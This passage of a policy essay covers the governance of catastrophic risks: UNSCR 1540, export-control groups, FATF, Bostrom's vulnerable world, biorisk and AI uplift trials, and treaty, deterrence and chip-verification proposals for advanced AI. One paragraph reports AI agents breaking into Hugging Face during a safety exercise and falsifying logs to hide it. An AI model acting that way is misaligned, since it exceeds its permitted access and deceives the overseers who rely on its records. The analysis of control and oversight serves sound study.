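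The objection is serious. Each of the five permanent members can veto a rule it dislikes, and all five have nuclear weapons, while most states bound by the resolution had no vote on it. In the Council's favour, it told states what to achieve and let their own parliaments write the laws. The resolution also requires no sanctions or other enforcement, according to Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540*. Sanctions would need a separate decision, which any permanent member could veto. So the Council can legislate for the whole world, but it lacks a world sovereign's power to make every state obey.

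### What states have reported

States were supposed to send their first reports within six months, by October 2004. In November 2025 the chair of the 1540 Committee told the Council that 185 states had sent one and eight had not. By August 2025, states had sent 539 reports, an average of fewer than three per reporting state in 21 years.

Reports contain little about enforcement. The 1540 Committee marks an X in each country's table wherever it finds a relevant measure, but its *1540 Matrices* warns that an X does not mean the country has fully met the obligation. Malaysia could have received an X for a law that its customs officers never used. Even by this generous measure, the Stimson Center's *UNSCR 1540 at 20 Years* describes progress as steady but slow.

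The Committee has little capacity to check for itself. Only six of its nine expert posts were filled in March 2026, according to *Non-Proliferation* (2026) by Security Council Report, a group that follows the Council's work. The Committee must also approve what its experts propose, and any one member can block a proposal. The United States wants to give the experts more freedom, while Russia wants them under strict direction. In 2022 Russia warned against letting the Committee become "an invigilator, controller or judge" (Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation (1540 Committee)*, 2022). Britain complained in March 2026 that unwarranted objections were still keeping the experts away from regional meetings (UK government's *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today*).

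The Committee's mandate runs until 30 November 2032, and it must complete its next full review by December 2027.

### Shared lists and national licences

Resolution 1540 tells states to control exports but does not list the goods. Four groups of supplier countries had already drawn up lists.

| Group | Founded | Members | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1974 | 48 | Nuclear materials and equipment |
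| Australia Group | 1985 | 42 and the EU | Chemicals, germs and the equipment for using them as weapons |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | 35 | Missiles and drones that could carry such weapons |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | 42 | Conventional arms and dual-use technology |

None of these groups is a treaty organisation. The members agree on a list, and each writes it into its own law. A company that wants to sell a listed item abroad applies for a licence from its own government, which considers the buyer and the likely use. In most of the groups, a government that refuses a licence tells the other members, who are expected to consult it before licensing a sale of the same item to the same buyer. Otherwise, a buyer refused by one member could simply go to another.

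Members change the lists by consensus, so any one of them can block an addition. This is a particular problem for the Wassenaar Arrangement because it includes Russia, which many of the other members have tried to cut off from military technology since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The arrangement replaced a Cold War committee that Western countries had used to keep technology from the Soviet bloc. The other members cannot simply remove Russia, which would neither leave nor vote for its own expulsion, according to an analysis cited by WorldECR (2024), a trade publication on export controls. Montenegro's government says Russia has also been blocking new members, according to The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025).

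Other members have responded by adopting the blocked controls on their own. In September 2024 the United States began allowing exports of some emerging technologies without a licence to countries whose controls matched its own, which gave those countries a commercial reason to maintain those controls. In September 2025 the European Commission expanded the EU's control list to include items that Russia had blocked, including quantum technology, semiconductor manufacturing equipment and advanced computing circuits, according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025).

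The older system has survived alongside these coalitions. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, an account of 2025 by the Swedish institute SIPRI, finds that all four groups still managed small updates to their lists and that nobody seriously tried to dismantle the groups. In February 2026, The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* discussed a possible application from China. Admitting China would bring a major manufacturer under the common rules but would also give one more government a veto.

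Russia's vetoes probably weaken controls on advanced military technology more than controls aimed at terrorists. Making a nerve agent does not require a quantum computer, and Russia cannot block additions to the Australia Group's list for chemical and biological weapons because it is not a member.

### A blacklist without a treaty

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is not based on a treaty either, but countries work hard to satisfy it. The G7 created it in 1989 to fight money laundering. Its standards now also cover terrorist financing and sanctions against people who finance the spread of weapons, and about 200 countries and territories have promised to follow them. Officials from other countries visit each one and judge whether its laws work in practice. FATF puts a country with serious failings on its "grey list" and publishes what the country must fix.

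The cost comes from banks, which tend to ask more questions, take longer over payments or drop customers in grey-listed countries, even though FATF does not tell them to avoid those countries. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. That figure may partly reflect investors who would have left anyway, since countries get listed because they have problems, but even a fraction of it would be more than most governments spend on customs.

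Pakistan was on the list from 2018 to 2022, mainly over terrorist financing. To get off it, Pakistan changed its laws, prosecuted militant leaders and worked through 34 required actions. The 1540 Committee has no comparable list and doesn't rank countries, and Russia would oppose letting it judge them as FATF does.

This pressure has limits. North Korea and Iran have spent years on FATF's harsher blacklist without giving way, partly because sanctions had already cut them off from most foreign banks. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but did not blacklist it, despite Ukraine's request. FATF's rules also have gaps in practice, because lawyers, accountants and agents who set up companies often escape financial-crime regulation. RUSI's *AQ Khan is Dead* reports that North Korea now hides its trade by exploiting the same gap that Khan used. The objection to the Council as a lawmaker applies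 at least as strongly to FATF, since about 40 members write the rules for everyone else.

### Unwilling and incapable governments

Export control is a weakest-link good when several countries make the same part. Suppose ten do, and nine of them stop 99% of illegal orders while the tenth stops 20%. On average they stop 91%, but a smuggler who knows which country is weakest will order from it and succeed four times out of five. Raising the tenth country's rate from 20% to 60% would halve the smuggler's chances, while making the other nine perfect wouldn't change them.

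Smugglers have the opposite difficulty when they need several different parts. If a machine needs five and the chance of getting each is 80%, the chance of getting all five on the first try is about 33%. If the fifth part is a chokepoint, made in only one country that stops 99% of illegal orders, the chance falls to 0.4%. Libya apparently never received the steel rotors for its full plant, so most of what it had bought was useless for enriching uranium. A coalition therefore does not need a reluctant country's help if its members make something that smugglers cannot replace. Controls on AI chips are based on the same idea.

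Where there is no chokepoint, somebody has to get even the weakest country to comply. Suppose export controls would cost a government $50 million and make its own people only $10 million safer. It will adopt them only if it faces a penalty or is offered a grant of more than $40 million. Suppose another government would get the same benefit but has no working customs service and would have to spend $500 million. A $100 million penalty would make it poorer and leave its exports uncontrolled. If foreign training and equipment cut its cost to $100 million, the same penalty would be enough, because complying would cost it a net $90 million.

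Outsiders cannot always tell whether a government is unable or unwilling to police private actors, and an unwilling one has good reason to claim that it lacks the means. Pakistan seems to have been both unable and unwilling. NTI's *AQ Khan revelations* describes how Japan and the United States helped Pakistan draft export laws and train border staff. Pakistan passed a new law in 2004, but President Pervez Musharraf pardoned Khan that year, and Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him. The United States wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan and did not push very hard for access to Khan.

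The 1540 Committee has received fairly few requests for help. Its chair told the Security Council in August 2025 that there had been 33, from 24 countries, according to the United Nations. The Committee mostly passes requests to states and organisations that might help, so the outcome depends on donors, as it did with smallpox. Rich countries have a selfish reason to pay, since smuggled cargo may be heading for their own ports.

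Where governments want to stop private traffickers, policing them does not meet the first condition for requiring a world sovereign, because licences and customs checks are cheap and help is available. Governments that profit from the trade may meet that condition. Financial pressure can change the behaviour of most of these governments, however, so only a protected or isolated state is likely to meet the second condition. A sovereign could replace a government that sheltered traffickers, but it would meet the third condition only if its customs officers were better at spotting false certificates.

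## When many people could cause a catastrophe

A.Q. Khan needed factories in several countries and a freighter to supply one enrichment plant, which gave the authorities many chances to notice. They would have far fewer if anyone could make a weapon comparable to a nuclear bomb from household goods. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom concludes that civilisation could survive such an invention only if states watched their own people much more closely and something made every state do so.

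### Easy nukes

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. Atomic bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines a world in which a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery would be enough. In that world, Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic version, a government would close physics departments, but some of the physicists it dismissed would guess the reason. After a few cities were destroyed, it would confiscate glass and batteries and raid people's homes, but some people would still hide what they needed.

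Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. According to his vulnerable world hypothesis, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. The two world wars and the 1918 flu together killed less than half that share of humanity.

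The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop a person or small group on their territory from doing something illegal.
- Nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual".

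Bostrom's term therefore covers both the anarchy among states and their incomplete control over their own people.

A weapon can be dangerous because it is very easy to make or because it is very destructive. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. But a single success would be enough to cause a global catastrophe if the same team could release a germ that killed billions. Bostrom does not claim that such a technology exists. He leaves the hypothesis open but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

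### Policing people and governing states

| Type | Bostrom's example | Cause of the catastrophe | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nukes | A few of the many people who could cause it want to | Policing within every state |
| 2a | A safe nuclear first strike | Powerful states gain by attacking | Governance among states |
| 2b | Much worse global warming | Huge numbers of people gain from slightly harmful acts | Governance among states |
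| 0 | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Nobody knows about the danger | More caution before the first use |

Better policing cannot stop a government from launching missiles. Bostrom notes that governments' strong control over their own populations may even have made wars bloodier, by helping them tax, conscript and spread propaganda. An authority that abolished every national arsenal would also not catch a person making a weapon from a battery and a sheet of glass.

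The two remedies are connected when a state could police its people but refuses, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, Bostrom writes, it would be "unacceptable if even a single state fails" to install the necessary controls.

He describes one form those controls might take, in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software checks the recordings, and officers investigate anything suspicious. He estimates that this would cost $140 per person each year, less than 1% of world GDP. He concedes that it could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He doesn't make an overall judgement about whether the protection would be worth it.

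Mistakes would cause a large part of the harm. Suppose 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people are plotting mass murder, and the system wrongly flags one innocent person in 1,000. It would flag 8 million innocent people, or 1,000 for every plotter. Bostrom thinks that after losing a few cities, the public would accept jailing 100 innocent people for every plotter. Even reaching that ratio would require a tenth as many false alarms.

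### How the risk grows with the number of people

This risk grows with the number of people just as the risk of nuclear war grows with the number of years. If each of N people independently has a yearly chance p of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

The table assumes that p is one in a million.

| People able to cause a catastrophe | Risk in one year |
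|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |

If a million people could each cause a catastrophe, the police would have to stop about 99% of attempts to keep the yearly risk at 1%. But a yearly risk of 1% adds up to 63% over a century, so keeping the risk over the century near 10% would mean stopping 99.9% of attempts.

Nobody knows p. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026) quotes the researcher David Manheim, who thinks people should first ask why there is so little terrorism. Most people do not want to commit it, and those who do rarely have the expertise. Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic, worries that AI will supply that expertise. p could then rise along with N, because a larger share of the people able to attack would want to. If 100,000 people each had a yearly chance of one in 100,000, the risk would again be 63%. Attempts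 also would not be fully independent, since one successful attack could inspire others.

Changing people's motives would probably help less than the formula suggests. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from this type of technology by only 5 or 10%, because we do not know how many attackers a future weapon would require. Suppose the number could be anything from one to 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the number of attackers makes a difference only if the number required lies between the original number and half of it. That twofold range covers about 0.3 of one tenfold range, or 7.5% of all four.

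### Mistakes by well-meaning people

People who mean well can also cause a catastrophe. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers people who all want to do good but judge the consequences differently. Suppose several laboratories make the same dangerous discovery and each must decide whether to publish it. If publication would do harm and each laboratory has a 16% chance of mistakenly thinking otherwise, the chance that at least one publishes is about 50% with four laboratories and 82% with ten. The formula is the same as for terrorists, except that p is now the chance of an honest mistake.

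One example is Thomas Austin, who released European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so but had not. Austin thought a few rabbits would do little harm, but they multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people who could each act alone share their evidence, or require a higher estimated benefit before acting when many others could also act. In one example, where the typical error in judging the benefit is 1, each of two people should act only if they estimate the benefit to be above 0.54, and each of four only if they estimate it to be above 1. The danger is that nothing new gets done. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their rule, and people who ignore the majority are sometimes right.

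Biologists have followed something like this rule with mirror life. Many of the molecules in living things come in only one of two mirror-image forms. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms, so immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise it. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such bacteria could cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants, and called for a halt to efforts to make them unless new evidence showed they were safe. Some of these scientists had hoped to build mirror cells.

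This is mutual restraint without a treaty or a police force. It was fairly easy to arrange because nobody could yet build a mirror bacterium, few laboratories were close to doing so, and researchers could still study mirror molecules for medicines. The same appeal would be much weaker if thousands of laboratories could build one in a month.

### Whether destruction is getting easier

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a response to a 2018 version of Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson says he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than 2,000 years ago. Anders Sandberg, a co-author of the paper on the unilateralist's curse, also found no strong trend. On one index of lethality, an assault rifle and a nuclear weapon did similar damage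 per dollar, and the larger weapons needed big support teams. Hanson also worries that reasoning from extreme cases leads to bad policy, and that Bostrom looked harder for new benefits of stronger government than for new dangers.

Past trends are weak evidence about a weapon that nobody has invented. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, recalls that Admiral Leahy predicted, as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also explains that the hypothesis is hard to test because it concerns every technology that people might ever develop, and the danger of each one depends on what else exists, just as fire does less damage in a town with fire engines.

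The evidence is more specific in biology. Ordering a gene cost several dollars per letter of DNA around 2000 and less than ten cents by the late 2010s, although prices have fallen more slowly since. But buyers still need the skill to use the DNA. Olvera observes in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that a project with seven steps, each with a 50% chance of working, succeeds less than 1% of the time. If AI made one step certain, the project would still succeed only 1.6% of the time. If it raised every step to 70%, the figure would be 8%. So the risk depends a lot on whether AI helps with laboratory work as well as planning.

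*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They spent eight weeks on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Half could use the internet and leading AI models with their safety filters switched off, while the other half had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

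AI may still have helped people in the trial. Those with AI did better in four of the five tasks and usually got further before they failed. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Far fewer people finished than they had expected, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

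Even the top of that range is small compared with the numbers in the table. If AI made 2.6 times as many people capable, a yearly risk of 0.1% would become 0.26%. An increase from 1,000 capable people to a million is a factor of 1,000.

That comfort may not last, because the trial used models from mid-2025. Joe Torres, a co-author of the trial, told Hindustan Times (*How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*) that the models often gave plausible but wrong answers. An analysis by the non-profit SecureBio and the think tank RAND, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, also found that the models frequently gave bad advice. Bad advice therefore held the novices back as well as their lack of hands-on skill, and better models could give better advice. AI already helps more with work on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices with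 AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet.

Newer trials have not settled the matter. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists results that range from no significant help to a clear benefit, mostly from small studies. Before releasing its Beam model, the AI company Reflection compared how well Beam and an existing model helped novices write a plan. In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection acknowledges that the results were not statistically significant and that the study involved no laboratory work.

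Companies that run closed models can refuse dangerous requests and ban the users who make them. A company cannot recall an open model once people have downloaded it, and users can remove its safeguards. The research group Epoch AI has found that open models trail the best closed ones by months rather than years. So if a closed model ever gives novices substantial help in the laboratory, governments may have little time to prepare before an open one does too.

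### Chokepoints and defences

Bostrom's short-term proposals are much milder than making everyone wear a camera around their neck. One is for governments to have a few closely monitored companies make DNA, instead of letting anybody buy a machine that does it. Many suppliers already check their customers and compare orders with the sequences of known dangerous organisms. In 2024 the United States told researchers with federal funding to buy from companies that do this. President Trump ordered a replacement for those rules in May 2025, and officials missed his 90-day deadline. By November 2026 the government had imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which Homeland Security News Wire says drew "tempered praise" from biosecurity experts.

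Screening is a weakest-link good if a customer refused by one supplier can go to another. But it doesn't have to be perfect if there are other barriers. Suppose that screening orders, restricting AI models and ordinary police work each stop 80% of attempts. If they fail independently, only 0.2³, or 0.8%, of attempts get past all three. Together they stop 99.2%, which is more than the 99% needed for a million people. This calculation is too optimistic if attackers who can evade one barrier can also evade the others.

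Defences reduce the damage from attempts that nobody stops. Vaccines, cleaner indoor air and early detection of outbreaks would help against both engineered and natural germs. Nielsen notes that markets undersupply such protection because much of it is a public good. But one country can sometimes justify paying for it alone, as with asteroids. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* (2026). A vaccine the lab helped to develop could protect people everywhere.

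Some defenders of open research argue that faster progress is safer because most dangerous inventions will eventually have an antidote. If a weapon arrives ten years before its antidote and the risk in between is 1% a year, the total risk is about 10%. Doubling the speed of all research would cut the gap to five years and the risk to about 5%. But after a vaccine is invented, it still has to be tested, manufactured and given to people, and faster research would not speed up those steps as much. It would be safer to speed up defences while slowing the most dangerous work, as Bostrom also recommends.

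### One world police force or many national ones

Suppose the million capable people are spread evenly over 200 states, so that each state has 5,000. If 190 states stopped every attempt and ten stopped none, the yearly risk would be about 5%. To bring it down to 1%, the ten would have to stop 80% of attempts, which requires competent police but not perfect ones. If only one state stopped none and the rest stopped every attempt, the risk would be 0.5%, which is still uncomfortably high.

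The requirement becomes stricter if plotters can move. If all of them went to the ten weakest states, those states would need to stop 99% of attempts. But people with advanced biological skills are concentrated in countries with large universities and drug companies, and most of those countries have capable police.

Most governments also want to stop mass murderers, who might strike at home, and Security Council Resolution 1540 already requires them to try. A small state would suffer only a small share of the harm from a worldwide pandemic, so it may spend too little on prevention. But richer countries gain by paying for its laboratories and inspectors, as they did by paying for smallpox eradication. A world police force would add little in such states. It would need the same local staff and informants, and it could find some areas as hard to enter as polio vaccinators do.

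A world sovereign would add more where a government could police its people but was unwilling to. Other states could put financial pressure on a small country, but they could not safely coerce a nuclear-armed one. Bostrom's strongest argument for acting early is that agreements take time, and somebody could publish a dangerous method tomorrow. The Security Council can act faster, as it did with Resolution 1540, but only if no permanent member uses its veto.

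A world police force would also be dangerous. In the 1970s the Khmer Rouge killed about a fifth of Cambodia's people, a larger share than the 15% in Bostrom's definition of devastation. Neighbouring Vietnam invaded and drove them from power, but nobody could do that to a world government. Nielsen asks whether surveillance could come with strong guarantees of liberty. He is hopeful, partly because most existing systems have had so little outside oversight that they could be much improved. Ostrom's case for local experiments applies here too, since national governments could separately try out surveillance with such guarantees.

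As long as only a few thousand skilled people could cause a catastrophe, policing them does not meet the first condition for requiring a world sovereign. Governments want to prevent such attacks and gain by helping one another. If millions could cause one, the first two conditions would probably hold, because a single great power that refused to police its people could endanger everyone. The third would hold only if a sovereign could watch the whole world closely without becoming as dangerous as the people it watched.

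## Advanced AI: what a treaty would have to do

Advanced AI is easier to police than engineered germs in one respect, because training the most capable systems takes thousands of specialised chips that few organisations can buy. A treaty could limit what people do with those chips. It would have to bind the United States and China, the leading competitors in the field, and keep working as researchers learn to train equally capable systems with fewer chips.

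Supporters of a treaty worry most about superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost every intellectual task. Such a system might pursue aims its developers never intended, or give whoever controlled it power over everyone else. Smaller losses of control have already happened. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs.

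### Which kind of good AI safety is

Safety research is close to a best-shot good. If one laboratory finds a reliable way to keep AI systems under control and publishes it, every developer can use it. But if the method makes training slower or more expensive, a developer in a hurry may leave it out.

If a single AI system could cause a global catastrophe, preventing dangerous systems is a weakest-link good, meaning that everyone's safety depends mostly on the least safe developer. Suppose nine developers each have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a tenth has a 10% chance. The total risk is about 10.8%, and making the nine perfectly safe would only reduce it to 10%.

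Slowing the race to build advanced AI would give safety researchers more time, but it requires mutual restraint, because a developer that slows down alone mostly lets a rival take its place.

### How the danger changes the game

Suppose states A and B can each race to build superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 0. A state that wins the race safely gains 10, and its rival loses 50 because it is then at the winner's mercy. If both race, each is equally likely to win, so a race that ends safely is worth −20 to each on average. In a catastrophe, each state loses 100. Let d be the chance that any one racing project causes a catastrophe. A state that races alone then has an expected payoff of 10(1 − d) − 100d.

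| d | A races alone | A and B both race | A holds back while B races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5 | −27.8 | −52.5 |
| 20% | −12 | −48.8 | −60 |
| 50% | −45 | −80 | −75 |

*Payoffs to A. If both hold back, A gets 0.*

At 5%, A does better by racing no matter what B does, so the two states face a prisoners' dilemma. At 20%, A wants to hold back if B does and to race if B races. This is a coordination problem, which a treaty can solve if each side can check on the other. At 50%, A would hold back even if B raced, so A would need no treaty.

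The changes come at about 9% and 37.5%. The lower figure depends on how much a state hopes to gain by winning, and the upper one on how much it fears losing. If the harm from losing were 20 instead of 50, the upper figure would fall to about 16%.

These percentages are beliefs, and governments may hold different ones. If A thinks the risk is 5% and B thinks it is 20%, A will race, and B will race because A does. Uncertainty about where the danger begins would also make promises harder to keep, as it did in the climate experiments.

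President Trump's public remarks fit the row for 5%. At a summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November 2026, he called the technology "almost completely good", according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. The next day he said "Whoever wins SI [super intelligence] wins" (Global Times, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026).

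### How a race makes developers careless

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how developers trade safety for speed. Each of n teams has a capability cᵢ, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level sᵢ between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest cᵢ − sᵢ finishes first. That team's AI is safe with probability sᵢ. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing to a rival.

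Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Cutting safety by a small amount raises a team's chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and replacing a rival's safe win with its own is worth es. The cut also makes disaster more likely in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when es/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses

s = μ/(ne), up to a maximum of 1.

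Now suppose every team can see the others' capability, and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. To overtake the leader, the second team would have to be less safe than the leader by at least Δ. It has no reason to do this as long as the leader's safety level is at most Δ/e, so the size of the lead limits how careful the leader can be.

The table shows the average risk of disaster when μ and e are both 1.

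| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 50% | 80% |
| All capabilities | 67% | 83% |

With more teams, the race is more dangerous because the leader is usually only just ahead. Less enmity makes it safer. If enmity (e) were 0.5 and nobody knew any team's capabilities, the risk would fall to zero with two teams and to 60% with five. Knowledge of capabilities increases the risk here because teams that know the race is close have more reason to cut corners on safety. This is a problem for a treaty because inspectors who confirm that a rival is complying may also reveal how far ahead it is.

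The model partly supports keeping chips from a rival. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that American laboratories need to keep their lead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A longer lead would let the leader be more cautious, if it chose to. But in the model, if export controls raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 and enmity from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety level would fall from 0.4 to 0.3.

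### A limit on training

The most detailed proposal for a treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that thinks superintelligence could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would halt the development of more capable AI but let people keep using today's safe applications.

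The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and monitor those that use more than 10²². Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about twenty times the ban's limit, so developers could not train another model on that scale.

Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it at a declared site and let inspectors monitor it. In practice an H100 might manage 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Sixteen of them would need about 18 days to reach 10²² operations and about five years to reach 10²⁴, so someone with an undeclared cluster of that size could not quickly train a banned system.

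The coalition would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. Members could impose sanctions on a country that broke the rules or didn't join, and could disable a dangerous project if sanctions failed.

One objection is that the limit would sacrifice new medicines and other benefits to prevent a danger that may not exist. Supporters reply that countries could lift the limit once they knew how to proceed safely, but nobody could undo an extinction. That reply persuades only people who think the danger is fairly likely. The limit could also become permanent if countries had no agreed test for ending it.

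The research ban raises a different difficulty because, unlike chips, algorithms aren't physical objects, and a researcher can develop one on a whiteboard. Governments might have to watch scientists and restrict what they publish, which would be hard to reconcile with free inquiry. Without the ban, though, better algorithms would gradually make the limit on training useless.

It is also unclear who could punish the United States or China, since neither could safely coerce the other. As with nuclear disarmament, a state could gain so much by cheating that detection would need to be almost certain. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their proposed agreement does not yet exist.

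### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on threats instead of a treaty. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They think major powers may soon face what they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. A state that saw a rival about to gain a decisive advantage through AI would sabotage the project, perhaps by hacking it and, if that failed, by attacking its data centres. Since every state could expect this, none would try to gain dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are describing this dynamic, not advocating attacks.

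The threat could be credible because the state making it would be protecting itself. Suppose B would lose 100 if A became dominant, and expects to lose 10 from A's retaliation if it attacks A's project successfully. B gains by attacking if it thinks the project has more than a 10% chance of making A dominant. If sabotage would only halve that chance, B gains only if it thinks the chance without sabotage is above 20%.

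A and B may judge the same project very differently, because a training run is much harder to interpret than a missile launch. A might know that its new data centre has only a 3% chance of producing a decisive advantage, while B sees a huge building and guesses 15%. B would then attack a project that A considered harmless. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that rivals make their red lines clear, build data centres away from cities and allow some inspections. Deterrence would therefore need some of the same verification as a treaty.

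*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that sabotage could escalate into war and would probably slow AI development without stopping it for good. Developers could also protect their projects so well against hackers that only a missile could stop them, and rivals would then have to choose between doing nothing and starting a war. The paper still favors deterrence over racing, because threats slow both sides down while a race speeds them up.

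### Inspectors or a joint project

Another proposal is an AI version of the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate. Its inspectors could visit data centres and test powerful models before companies released them. Companies would object that inspectors might leak trade secrets. Like the IAEA, the agency would probably have to rely on governments to punish violators.

A joint project would go further. One international laboratory would do all the most dangerous work, and nobody else would be allowed to train a system above a certain size. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed a similar arrangement for uranium. In the race model, a single team can choose full safety because it has no rival to hurry it.

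The laboratory's host country or a group of its staff would be tempted to seize it. Members could reduce this risk by spreading the chips over several countries and dividing the access codes, so that no government could run the model alone. But these measures would not make the leading country or its rival willing to stop first, and the same problem defeated the Baruch Plan.

### Verification through chips

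All these schemes depend on knowing where the chips are and what people are doing with them. The supply chain has several chokepoints, which helps. Nvidia designs most of the advanced chips, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print their finest patterns. If these companies recorded every sale, inspectors could start from a good list of new chips.

The United States already uses these chokepoints to limit China's access to AI chips, but China can partly get around them. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power by renting overseas data centres and another 7% from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. The US Commerce Department restricted remote access on 16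 November 2026. Even if it closed both routes completely, China would keep about three-fifths of the computing power in that forecast.

Export controls also give China a reason to build its own supply chain, as Trump has acknowledged. A Chinese supply chain would weaken a future treaty, because inspectors would need to watch Chinese factories as closely as Taiwanese ones. China also has chokepoints through its supply of gallium and germanium, which manufacturers use in chips and military equipment. It has suspended, but not ended, its curbs on exporting them to the United States. Neither country can therefore use trade to force the other into a treaty without risking harm to itself.

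Large data centres are hard to hide. A site with 100,000 H100s needs well over 100 megawatts, and satellites can see its buildings and cooling equipment. But sixteen H100s use only about 20 kilowatts, roughly as much as two or three home electric-car chargers.

Inspectors inside a declared site would still have to work out what the chips were doing, because the same chip can train a new model or answer questions with an old one. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips occasionally save a record of the model they are working on. The developer would hand over a log of its training, and inspectors would check the records against it. If 1% of the chips at a site had taken part in a secret training run, checking 300 chips at random would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

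Inspectors could also attach devices to the cables to limit traffic between groups of chips. Training a large model usually requires chips to exchange far more data than answering questions does, so a limit could prevent the groups from training a new system together while still letting them serve customers.

Mauricio Baker and colleagues concluded in 2025 that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI by combining security features on chips, separate monitoring devices and people such as whistleblowers, but warned that nobody had yet built or stress-tested many of the necessary technologies. A government trying to cheat could tamper with any chip it held, and chips sold before the treaty might lack monitoring features.

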